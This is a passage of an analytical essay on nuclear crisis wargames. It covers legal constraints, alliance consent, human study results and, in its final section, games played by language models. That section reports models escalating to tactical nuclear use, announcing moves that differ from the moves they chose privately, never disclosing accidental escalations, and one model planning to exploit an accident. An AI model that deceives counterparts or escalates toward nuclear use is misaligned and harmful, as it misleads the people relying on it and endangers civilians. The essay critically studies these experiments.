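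The critics have a good point that goes beyond national pride. A Lithuanian player could have ordered troops to fight on the first night and asked the German brigade already in the country for help. The German team might still have hesitated, but it would have been deciding whether to join a battle rather than whether to start one against a corridor that grew stronger every hour.

The game also gave NATO little warning. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, doubted that the alliance would be "asleep at the wheel" while Russia massed troops and laid mines. Gabuev conceded to Meduza that European governments would probably have had intelligence reports and reacted sooner, and that nobody knows what would have happened then.

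Drüten replied to the critics that modelling Lithuania's full response would need a separate game. That is a fair defence of a game about German decisions, but it also means the game can't support the many headlines claiming that Russia could take Marijampolė within days. Cohen cites the coverage as an example of the press focusing on how a game ends, when professional designers are usually more interested in how the players got there.

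The game can support a claim about how its players reasoned. Former German officials spent three days looking for partners, although they were legally free to act. Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian analyst who played Russia's military chief, said his team knew that the Germans would hesitate, "and this was enough to win", as quoted in The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato*. He was right about the former officials he played against. It is much less certain that a Russian general would make the same guess about a real German cabinet and risk an army on it.

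### Where law enters the decision

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves and one another if an armed attack occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that a state can claim to be defending another only if the victim says it has been attacked and asks for help. Lithuania's request would therefore have mattered legally, but the game had no Lithuanian player to make it. Legal argument also helped the attacker. According to ERR News, presenting the invasion as a humanitarian mission was enough for the American side to decline to invoke NATO's Article 5.

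Domestic law determines who must agree to military action. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, each member carries out its promises according to its own constitution. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents have often fought without a declaration, as in Korea. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, by which time a nuclear exchange could be over. Without Congress's approval, the president generally has to withdraw the forces after 60 days.

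Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must serve a military purpose and distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) reports that the US military applies these principles, with legal counsel, when it draws up its preplanned nuclear options. Much of the legal work therefore happens long before a crisis, when officers decide which options to include. If a wargame designer writes the strike options without a lawyer, players may be offered an attack that no real president would have as an option.

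These rules leave a lot open to interpretation. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it couldn't decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Designers of nuclear crisis games often put players in that position.

### The quarantine of 1962

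During the Cuban missile crisis, law affected how Kennedy responded more than whether he did. Lawyers traditionally regarded a blockade as an act of war, but on 19 October 1962 Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, told Kennedy's advisers that a "defensive quarantine" could be lawful if the Organization of American States (OAS) approved it under the region's mutual defence treaty. The government's lawyers chose not to rely on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, because no attack had yet occurred and other countries might later have used the same argument to attack a neighbour for accepting missiles.

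There were also diplomatic reasons. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that a legal basis would have some influence on Soviet leaders. Because the quarantine covered only offensive weapons and let food and fuel through, Kennedy could also contrast it with the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on 22 October. The next day the OAS voted 19 to 0 for it, with Uruguay abstaining until its delegate received instructions. Kennedy then signed the formal order, which took effect on the morning of the 24th.

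It is hard to see the OAS vote as a real veto, because Kennedy had committed himself in public before the vote. His European allies had even less say. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, flew to Paris to brief President Charles de Gaulle and confirmed that he had come to inform him, not to consult.

Acheson had wanted an air strike and thought the lawyers were irrelevant. "The propriety of the Cuban quarantine is not a legal issue," he told a meeting of international lawyers in 1963. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the crisis, later argued that law had counted against some options, helped the government justify the one it chose, and provided an organisation where it could win support, though law hadn't dictated the choice. Chayes had an interest in finding that lawyers mattered, but his version fits the events better than Acheson's, because Meeker's advice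 affected what the navy's action was called, which body approved it and when it began.

An escalation ladder would leave out most of this, because a player simply picks a blockade or doesn't, as one option among many. Kennedy's advisers were also choosing how the action would look to Moscow and Latin American governments. A player who doesn't have to convince the OAS has no reason to think about that.

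### One person's authority to launch

Law does much less to restrain the most important decision in nuclear games, which is whether to use nuclear weapons. A US president alone has the authority to order their use and needs nobody else's approval. Kos and Gibbons trace this arrangement to August 1945, when Harry Truman learned that the military was planning to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan. To restrain the generals, he told military leaders not to do so without his explicit approval.

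In practice, a president who heard of an incoming attack would hold an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, legal advisers and others. The law doesn't require this consultation, and the president can ignore the advice. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, said they would then offer the president lawful alternatives.

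Nobody has tested how well that would work. Robert Kehler, another former head of the command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubts about an order's legality he would say he wasn't ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. An officer would also find it hard to object to an option that lawyers had already checked, unless circumstances made it unlawful, for example because nobody had attacked. The armed forces don't encourage such questions. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could be sure that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

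A game in which one player can order a nuclear strike is therefore realistic about an American president's legal power, but less so about how presidents have used it. Kos and Gibbons studied every administration from Truman's to Biden's and found that presidents consulted advisers, though they didn't always follow their advice, and tried to avoid nuclear use even when they threatened it.

### How much difference does consent make?

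A game with one decision-maker could greatly overstate the risk of an action that needs several people's approval. Suppose a leader would approve a strike with probability 0.7. If two allied leaders must also agree, and each independently approves with the same probability, the chance of a strike falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34.

Allied leaders don't decide independently, however. They read the same intelligence, talk to each other and may all be afraid of the same thing. Suppose that with probability *c* something of this kind makes all three decide alike, and that otherwise they decide separately. If each approves with probability *p*, the chance that all three approve is

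*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³.

With *p* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.5, the chance is 0.52. If the three always decide alike, the chance is 0.7 again, so requiring two extra consents makes no difference.

An ally may also act without asking. Suppose that when the three fail to agree, there is a probability *e* that one of them does something on its own that leads to the strike anyway. With independent decisions, the total risk is now

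0.34 + 0.66*e*.

If *e* is 0.2, the risk is about 47%. Once *e* is above roughly 0.54, the risk is higher with the alliance than with the single leader. In the extreme case, where any of the three can start the war alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

| Who decides | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|
| One leader | 70% |
| Three leaders who must all agree, deciding independently | 34% |
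| The same three, with a 50% chance that they all decide alike | 52% |
| Three independent leaders, any of whom can act alone | 97% |

Vetoes also make an attack on the alliance more likely, because they make the alliance less likely to fight back. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if nobody responds to an invasion and loses 15 if the alliance fights. If one leader decides and will fight with probability 0.7, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −7.5, so it does not invade. If three leaders must consent, each independently with probability 0.7, the probability of a response falls to 0.34. The attacker's expected payoff rises to about 1.5, so it invades. Gady described roughly this calculation.

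These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that a designer can't correct a two-player game for missing allies just by subtracting something, because the designer might need to add something instead.

### Games with players for the allies and lawyers

A fair test would run the same crisis many times, sometimes with a player as the ally and sometimes with the ally only described in the scenario. No published study of a nuclear crisis appears to have done this. The Marijampolė game had players for the United States and Poland, but its organisers ran it only once. The German team might well have behaved the same way if the organisers had replaced the American player with a written notice that Washington wouldn't help.

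RAND's two games of the 1950s come closest to a comparison. Players held back from using nuclear weapons in the social scientists' version, where specialists played the governments, but not in the mathematicians' version. The extra players may not be the reason, because the games also differed in many other ways.

Richard Brody's 1963 experiment with the Inter-Nation Simulation was better controlled but addressed a different question. Its countries belonged to two blocs, each led by a nuclear power, and every country had its own players. The blocs became less cohesive after nuclear weapons spread to their weaker members. This is evidence that allies with their own players can drift away from their leader, which allies described only in a briefing never do. The experiment doesn't show whether this drift would change how a nuclear crisis ends.

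LRT compares the Marijampolė game with a 2016 BBC programme, *World War Three: Inside the War Room*, in which Russia occupied much of Latvia. In the BBC game, the Americans sent forces and worked with Britain to assemble a coalition, but much of Europe hesitated and the allies never triggered Article 5. European hesitation therefore appeared in both games, with American help in one and without it in the other. Two games made for the media by people who wanted to start a debate are weak evidence of a general pattern.

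There is even less evidence about the effect of lawyers. Some military games include a legal adviser, but no published results seem to compare the same nuclear crisis played with and without one. An adviser could sometimes make a team more willing to strike. If a team proposed to destroy a city, a lawyer might object, and then do what Hyten described and suggest a smaller strike on a military target. A team that would have abandoned the first plan on its own might find the second one easier to approve.

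## How much of a result comes from who plays and how the game is built?

Human wargames vary widely in how often they end in nuclear use. In one series, no team used nuclear weapons in a border crisis, while in another, players used them in about three games in four. Players are equally safe in every wargame, so the lack of danger can't by itself explain this variation. To explain it, we have to look at who played, what they had to do in the scenario and how the rules worked.

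### Officials who held back

The best evidence on senior players comes from *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018), a study of the records of 26 US political-military games from 1958 to 1972. The senior civilian and military officials who took part mostly declined to use nuclear weapons, and afterwards they explained their decisions to one another.

Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason. According to Ludvik, players mentioned deterrence in twelve games, practicality (the view that nuclear weapons weren't militarily necessary) in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three and the wish not to set a precedent in one. Elsewhere in his review, Ludvik gives the number for ethics as two. A game could count under several headings. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I.

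Players gave retaliation as a reason for holding back in almost half of these games, even though it couldn't hurt them. People can evidently take an imaginary counter-attack seriously without fearing for their lives, which weakens the criticism that players without fear will be reckless. But if players hardly ever launch, a game can't show whether fear would have made them even more careful or made some of them panic.

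Ludvik notes that the restraint is hard to interpret without knowing what scenario the players faced. Pauly's appendix describes one game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO stayed out, nobody would expect nuclear use. The DETEX game is more informative. A participant said its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attack.

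Ludvik also thinks that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons are debatable. In the game EPSILON 72, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and doubted that anyone could control the escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, but Ludvik would have counted it as practicality too. Such disagreements affect the explanation for the players' restraint more than the finding that they held back.

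Players rarely mentioned ethics, and Ludvik concludes from this that few policymakers shared a nuclear taboo. That conclusion may be premature, because people with moral objections can still argue in practical terms, especially if they expect those terms to persuade their colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* makes a related point about RAND in the 1950s, where many participants in nuclear gaming had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War.

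Senior players don't always show restraint. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger played in Proud Prophet, a 1983 game that ended in an all-out nuclear exchange. Despite their experience, the players mistakenly believed that small nuclear strikes would stay limited.

### Are students and the public less cautious?

Ludvik reports that the officials Pauly studied were much more cautious than the Stanford University undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. He takes this as a warning against using surveys of the public to predict what leaders would do. Pauly also distinguished between the public and leaders in a talk at Harvard. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* summarises his starting point: recent research casts doubt on whether the American public has a norm against nuclear use, but the public doesn't make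 the decision.

The Stanford comparison can't show that expertise caused the difference, because expertise wasn't randomly assigned. The students and officials also differed in age and in what they knew about nuclear war, and the officials were playing in front of colleagues who might remember a reckless decision.

Surveys have a similar limitation. In the 2017 survey about Iran, a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike, but the researchers didn't ask a group of senior officials the same question. We can't measure the gap between the public and officials by comparing that survey with Pauly's games, because the games involved different scenarios and were played about half a century earlier.

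### SIGNAL and the objection in Science

In *Next-generation wargames* (Science, 2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued for running wargames as controlled experiments. Their own example was SIGNAL, in which three players lead imaginary countries on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they build towns, collect resources and try not to lose territory, and the highest score wins. They can trade, negotiate and deceive each other. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. A high-yield nuclear card permanently destroys six hexagons, and a low-yield card destroys one.

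The online version of SIGNAL has fixed rules and no umpires. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021, *Experiences with SIGNAL*) put time limits on some actions to add pressure, and borrowed the look and sound of popular video games such as Civilization to keep people interested. Most of the recorded sessions used paid participants, but about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public.

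*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games, with 1,275 player records. Some players came through a university laboratory and others through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In 209 games, the two nuclear countries had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

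Reddie and Goldblum published regression results, and it is possible to work out the rates of nuclear use from them. For the games with only high-yield weapons, the logarithm of the odds of nuclear use was 0.981, so the probability was

1 / (1 + *e*^−0.981) ≈ 0.73.

With the extra weapons it was also about 73%. The odds of nuclear use rose by only 2%, which could easily be chance. But even with 425 games the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the extra weapons cutting the odds by a third or raising them by more than half.

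Players knew which round was the last, so they could use nuclear weapons then without fear of retaliation. This seems to have made little difference. Of the games that were still non-nuclear when the last round began, about 26% went nuclear in it, compared with an average of about 22% for the earlier rounds, assuming every game ran for five rounds. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the last round, the share of games with nuclear use fell to 63%, but removing any round also removes a chance to use nuclear weapons.

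The scoring is a better reason to doubt that we can learn much about real crises from the 73% figure. Players competed for the highest relative score, so destroying a rival's towns could help them win, and the only loss was part of a map. Reddie and Goldblum used imaginary countries so that opinions about real ones wouldn't influence the players. They acknowledge a trade-off between this and external validity.

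In their letter to Science, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected that players unlike real decision-makers can tell us little about policy. Reddie and Goldblum later looked for signs of this problem in their data. The number of players with a college degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or experience in national security made little difference to whether nuclear weapons were used in a game. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, but the evidence for this was weak. But high-yield weapons were more likely to be used in games with more players from national security jobs.

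This doesn't answer the objection, because people with national security jobs are still very different from a president or defence secretary, and very few of the players were over 50. Reddie and Goldblum also cite a 2022 article by Joshua Kertzer, who found that researchers tend to exaggerate the difference between elites and the public. Much of his evidence concerns how the two groups respond when an experimenter changes something. That evidence supports using ordinary players to test whether a new weapon makes nuclear use more likely, but it doesn't justify treating their rate of nuclear use as an estimate for leaders. The letter's objection is therefore much stronger against the 73% than against the comparison between the two arsenals.

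### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used more experienced players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Over two years, 580 people in 115 teams played their International Crisis Wargame. They played at universities and military colleges in the United States, in Thailand, Norway and Argentina, and online. More than half were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience.

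Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a country in dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, claimed the territory and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that the enemy had such a weapon to use against them. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of these conditions, both or neither.

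No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons. Of the teams that had the cyber weapon, 21% of those that weren't vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons.

Since 9% is only about ten teams, the difference between 21% and 11% could be chance. But if the cyber weapon had no effect, the chance that all the teams using nuclear weapons would come from the half that had it would be well under 1%. This is good evidence that the cyber weapon made nuclear use more likely in the game. Players seem to have been overconfident about the cyber weapon. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams that didn't have it wrote it into their plans anyway.

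The vulnerable teams didn't rush to strike before they lost the ability to. Many players said the vulnerability made them more restrained, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. This is evidence against the idea that vulnerability alone makes people strike first, but these players knew about the danger without being frightened by it. The rate of nuclear use also doesn't show that some teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate launches, which could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

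Schneider and colleagues see the low rate of nuclear use as evidence that the nuclear taboo remains strong. Their players' comments are more ambiguous, because someone who wants to avoid catastrophic deaths may object to killing foreigners or fear retaliation against their own country. The teams may also have restrained some players, whereas in SIGNAL each player could decide alone. One of Schneider's players reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

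The International Crisis Wargame had no opposing team and no adjudication. Each team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and never saw how the enemy responded. This made it easier to compare teams, because they all faced the same situation. But it left out the exchange of moves that can lead people to outcomes they didn't intend.

### How many chances did the players have?

The 73% in SIGNAL and the 9% in the International Crisis Wargame measure different things. A SIGNAL game counts as nuclear if either of two players uses a nuclear weapon in any of five rounds. A team in the International Crisis Wargame makes one decision in each scenario. If there are *n* chances to use nuclear weapons, and the probability each time is *h*, the chance of at least one use is

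1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

With ten chances to use nuclear weapons in a SIGNAL game, a 73% rate of nuclear use per game corresponds to about 12% per chance. If the International Crisis Wargame had given its teams ten independent chances at 9% each, they would have used nuclear weapons in about 61% of games.

These calculations are only illustrative, because a SIGNAL player's decision in one round affects the next and an ordinary round of competition is much less serious than an invasion. But they show that much of the difference between 73% and 9% could come from the number of decisions players make. Longer games will usually have higher rates of nuclear use even if the players are no more aggressive.

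### How the list of options affects the answer

Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with 208 people. Respondents read about a rival's plan for a military base nearby, a cyber attack from an unknown source and a nuclear threat. They could recommend to their leader as many responses as they liked.

Among people whose country had only high-yield nuclear weapons, 33% recommended nuclear use at least once, compared with 64% of those whose country also had low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. But the second group had three nuclear options instead of one, and people could recommend an option without preferring it. Only about 9% of the first group and 15% of the second ranked nuclear use as their top recommendation, and that difference could be due to chance.

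The same respondents can therefore appear very willing or fairly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, depending on whether researchers count every option they selected or only their favourite. The format can also change a weapon's apparent effect. The additional weapons nearly doubled the recommendation rate in the survey but hardly changed it in SIGNAL. A designer who finds an effect in only one format should be cautious about expecting it in a real crisis.

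### Rules, umpires and sponsors

Designers have long known that a badly built game can produce misleading behaviour. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) listed such failures for the US Naval War College in *Wargame Pathologies*. They relied on experience and design theory, so the list is useful for finding problems but doesn't show how common or large they are.

One problem is the bias towards action that League and Dawson described. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players may "stir things up". Players' time is expensive, so organisers have a reason to keep everyone busy, whereas a real government might spend two days waiting for a reply. Players may also escalate because nobody has made their goals clear. An officer told to defeat one country might do so in a way that starts a war with a much stronger one. The game has then left out a political consequence, which the designer could restore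 by explaining that a wider war counts as failure.

Players can also exploit a rule with no real equivalent. In a naval computer game, one officer kept his ships' radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew this meant missiles were approaching, so he turned on the radars and fired. He played the game well, but he relied on a warning that a real captain wouldn't get.

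Most professional games have to end on schedule. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay included with the list, explains that organisers often skip ahead to the part they want to study. The umpires must then decide what happened in between, including what the players would have done. If organisers skip a week of a nuclear crisis, they may leave out a compromise the players would have reached in that time.

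Umpires can be wrong even when they use a computer. Rubel describes a game in which the commanders of the American side's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The organisers eventually found that the program made those aircraft only 25% effective at night, because that part of it predated the aircraft's modern night-vision equipment. In a nuclear crisis game, an error like this could make conventional weapons look inadequate and give players a false reason to use nuclear ones.

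Sponsors may want a particular answer. Rubel says some have the planning and evaluation done in advance, choose the people who will discuss the results and then call the discussion a wargame. He thought this probably could not be fixed while budgets and careers depended on the outcome, and suggested an independent inspector of wargames. According to PolicyEd, organisations have also changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. Outsiders often struggle to check for this because, as Reddie (2024) points out in a lecture, organisations restrict access to game data and often treat their designs as intellectual property.

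These problems can bias results in different directions. Boredom and a list full of military options would tend to increase escalation, while a sponsor who wants a new weapon to look safe might prefer a game that doesn't escalate.

### The range of human results

There is no single human rate of nuclear use in wargames:

| Game or survey | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pauly's 26 games | Senior US officials | Mostly no nuclear use |
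| International Crisis Wargame, first scenario | Mixed, many senior professionals | 0% of teams |
| International Crisis Wargame, second scenario | Mixed, many senior professionals | 9% of teams (0% to 21%, depending on the cyber conditions) |
| SIGNAL | Students, paid online workers and volunteers | 73% of games |
| SIGNAL survey, any recommendation | Survey respondents | 33% or 64%, depending on the weapons |
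| SIGNAL survey, top recommendation | Survey respondents | 9% or 15%, depending on the weapons |

Even a large and careful series may be unsuitable for such a table. CSIS (2024), a Washington research institute, ran games in which players acted as military commanders who could recommend nuclear use. It deliberately played down politics and didn't try to estimate how likely nuclear use would be, so the share of its games that went nuclear wasn't meant to measure that likelihood.

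The 9% from the International Crisis Wargame is probably the most relevant figure for experienced players facing an invasion and a possible nuclear attack. But it describes a single decision against an opponent who never responds. Nobody knows what those teams would have done over ten or twenty turns against people trying to beat them. SIGNAL's players did face opponents over repeated turns, but they were trying to win a board game.

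Rates of nuclear use among human players therefore range from zero to about 73%, even though none of the players were in danger. That spread is wider than the gaps between real and imaginary choices in the experiments on moral decisions. Fear and politics may still matter, but a critic can't attribute a high rate of nuclear use to their absence without checking who played, what the rules were and how many chances the players had to use nuclear weapons. The fairest way to compare two kinds of player is to give both the same game, with the same options, number of turns and method of counting. A few researchers have done this with human experts and language models.

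## What have games played by AI models found, and which pressures did they include?

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional US-China crisis to 107 national security experts and to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices but differed on many individual actions. Payne summarizes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

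The models were also poor at playing different kinds of people. When they simulated a team's discussion before deciding, the imaginary players agreed too easily. Their choices didn't change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In October 1962, Curtis LeMay and John F. Kennedy had the same evidence about the missiles in Cuba and disagreed about what to do. A model that plays both men the same way can't show how the choice depends on who decides.

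Unlike the US-China game, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) included nuclear options. Eight simulated nations, each run by a copy of the same model, chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models in the study escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

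In that game, another language model acted as umpire and described the consequences of the nations' moves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in designs like this a model's wording determines "both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". If the umpire exaggerates the effect of a border patrol, the players may escalate in response to a threat that no player made.

### Payne's 21 games

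Payne's study, published in February 2026, used fixed formulas to adjudicate the games. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a larger army.

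At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic attack in 76%. Each model made 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice. The share of appearances in which each model reached a given level was:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
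| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

A rate of 95% means 20 of 21 games. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself in a test of alliance leadership for all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, their game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Players always had milder options, so Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* was too strong in reporting that nuclear escalation was "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario.

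Nuclear use was also much rarer per move than per game. The games contained about 650 moves, counting each side's separately. Payne's tables imply that between 32 and 70 of them, or roughly 5% to 11%, were at the level he counts as nuclear use. The lower figure counts one move for each time a model reached that level in a game. The upper figure counts the 28 moves at that level that had a following turn, plus all 42 final moves, as if every one of those had also reached it. As in SIGNAL, a modest rate per decision can produce a very high rate per game.

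The way Payne counts nuclear use may also inflate the figure slightly. Each action on his escalation ladder has a number, and he counts anything from 450 (limited nuclear use) upwards as tactical nuclear use. But a threat to destroy the enemy's cities is 850, so a side that jumped straight to this threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne says players threatened strategic attacks three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these threats came in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, the true number of games with nuclear use would be 17 out of 21, or 81%.

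No player chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating move players chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied more between scenarios than the other models' did. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline, and lost all four of those games that it played against other models. It used them in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, and won six. On the last turn of a race for rare minerals, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

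The deadline may not be the only reason for this change, because Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without one. The scenarios without deadlines were about alliance leadership and a rising power challenging an established one. Those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the player's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, but he thinks the deadline is the main cause because GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across the scenarios of each type.

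### How one turn works

Each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next action, announces a move, and privately chooses a move that may differ from the announced one. Both sides decide at the same time, so neither can see what the other is doing that turn.

The program compares the two actions, and the side that went higher on the ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap. The territory balance starts at or near zero, and a side that gets 5 points ahead wins immediately. If neither side does, the side with more territory wins when time runs out.

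In Claude's game against itself, side A was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and close to defeat. On turn 7, A threatened to destroy the enemy's cities, which has a value of 850. Side B threatened only A's forces, which has a value of 350. The gap was

850 − 350 = 500,

and A gained enough territory to win the game.

A could gain so much from a threat only because nuclear use had already begun, on turn 4. Until one side uses a nuclear weapon, the program scores a threat against cities as 350 instead of 850. Without the earlier nuclear use, the gap would have been 350 − 350 = 0, and A would have gained little or nothing. Payne added this rule to separate threatening nuclear use from carrying it out. But it also gives players a reason to cross the nuclear threshold, because doing so raises the score of their later threats.

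The players saw verbal descriptions of the actions but not these numbers. They could still learn that escalating further usually helped them, because they saw the territory balance and the results of earlier turns.

If both sides in the game made limited nuclear strikes, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. But players lost no points for killing civilians, and territory was worth the same whether or not anyone could still live there. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

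### The accidents came from a random rule

The "accidents" in 86% of the games came from a random rule that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war, though press reports often presented them as the models' own mistakes. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, even just a warning, the program could replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the player whose action had changed learned that it was an accident.

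This rule would produce accidents in most games of this kind, whoever was playing. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, which is about 13 per game. If each had a 15% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.85¹³ ≈ 88%.

With a 10% chance each time, it would be about 75%. The models did affect the number of accidents, because accidents could happen only after a nuclear-level action. But the 86% doesn't measure how often the models misjudged a situation.

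The rule also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the program raised both to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on turn 4 of a game in which it expected a first strike. Some footnotes in Payne's paper say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text and Payne's online summary attribute both cases to accidents.

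Accidents may also have increased the rate of tactical nuclear use. A player that threatened the enemy's forces was one step below limited nuclear use, so any accident would have turned the threat into a strike. Payne's figures for all-out war include accidents, and his figures for tactical use probably do too.

We can learn more about the models from how they responded to accidents. The program told a player when its action had been an accident and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no player ever disclosed an accident. In one game, Gemini planned to use its accident to look more reckless than it was.

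### Did the game encourage the models to escalate?

Payne required each player to explain how its action fitted its forecast of its opponent's action. A player that chose an action lower than the forecast had to explain why this was "strategically optimal", while one that matched or exceeded the forecast had to explain only why it accepted the risk.

This could have created a demand effect, because players had to meet a stricter test to justify restraint than to justify escalation. A player that expects its opponent to explode a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, and chooses sanctions in response, has to argue that sanctions are the best move available. If it chooses its own nuclear demonstration instead, it only has to say that the stakes justify the danger. The models wrote this explanation in the same response as their decision, so they may have favoured the action that was easier to justify.

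But the instruction compares an action with the player's forecast, not with the top of the ladder. Two players who expect aggression may push each other to escalate, while two who expect restraint can hold back without special justification. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, which may help explain why its game against itself stayed calm. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude received the instruction, so it can't explain on its own why GPT-5.2 was more restrained in games without deadlines. Payne didn't run the games without the instruction, so we don't know how large its effect was.

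The scenarios contain more obvious cues. One told players that another country was about to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another said the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. In a third, State Alpha learned that its conventional forces were weaker and that it must rely on nuclear deterrence.

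Claude sometimes treated cues like these as orders. In one game it cited its role as aggressor and the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" as reasons it must press its advantage. But it could also resist them, as in one game where the scenario included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack. Claude began that game by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence had "significant gaps".

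Payne considers a related objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to act out the Cold War. He replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same briefings. That difference shows that the briefings didn't fully determine the models' behavior, but they could still have made all three more aggressive by a similar amount.

The scoring may matter more than any wording. On the last turn of the minerals race, the side with more territory wins everything and the other side gets nothing. Let *V* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that a nuclear strike will give the losing side the lead, and *C* the cost of having used nuclear weapons. The losing side should strike if

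*pV* − *C* > 0.

On the last turn, *C* is close to zero because there is no time for retaliation and the player no longer needs its forces. Any chance of success therefore makes a strike worthwhile. A real leader would still face the enemy's response after the deadline.

GPT-5.2 seems to have understood this. In another game with a deadline, it wrote that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)". Its increase from 17% to 100% may therefore show that it could recognise when the rules favoured nuclear use, rather than that deadlines make it less restrained. But incentives don't fully explain its behaviour, because territory also decided the games without deadlines, and GPT-5.2 mostly held back in those even while it was losing.

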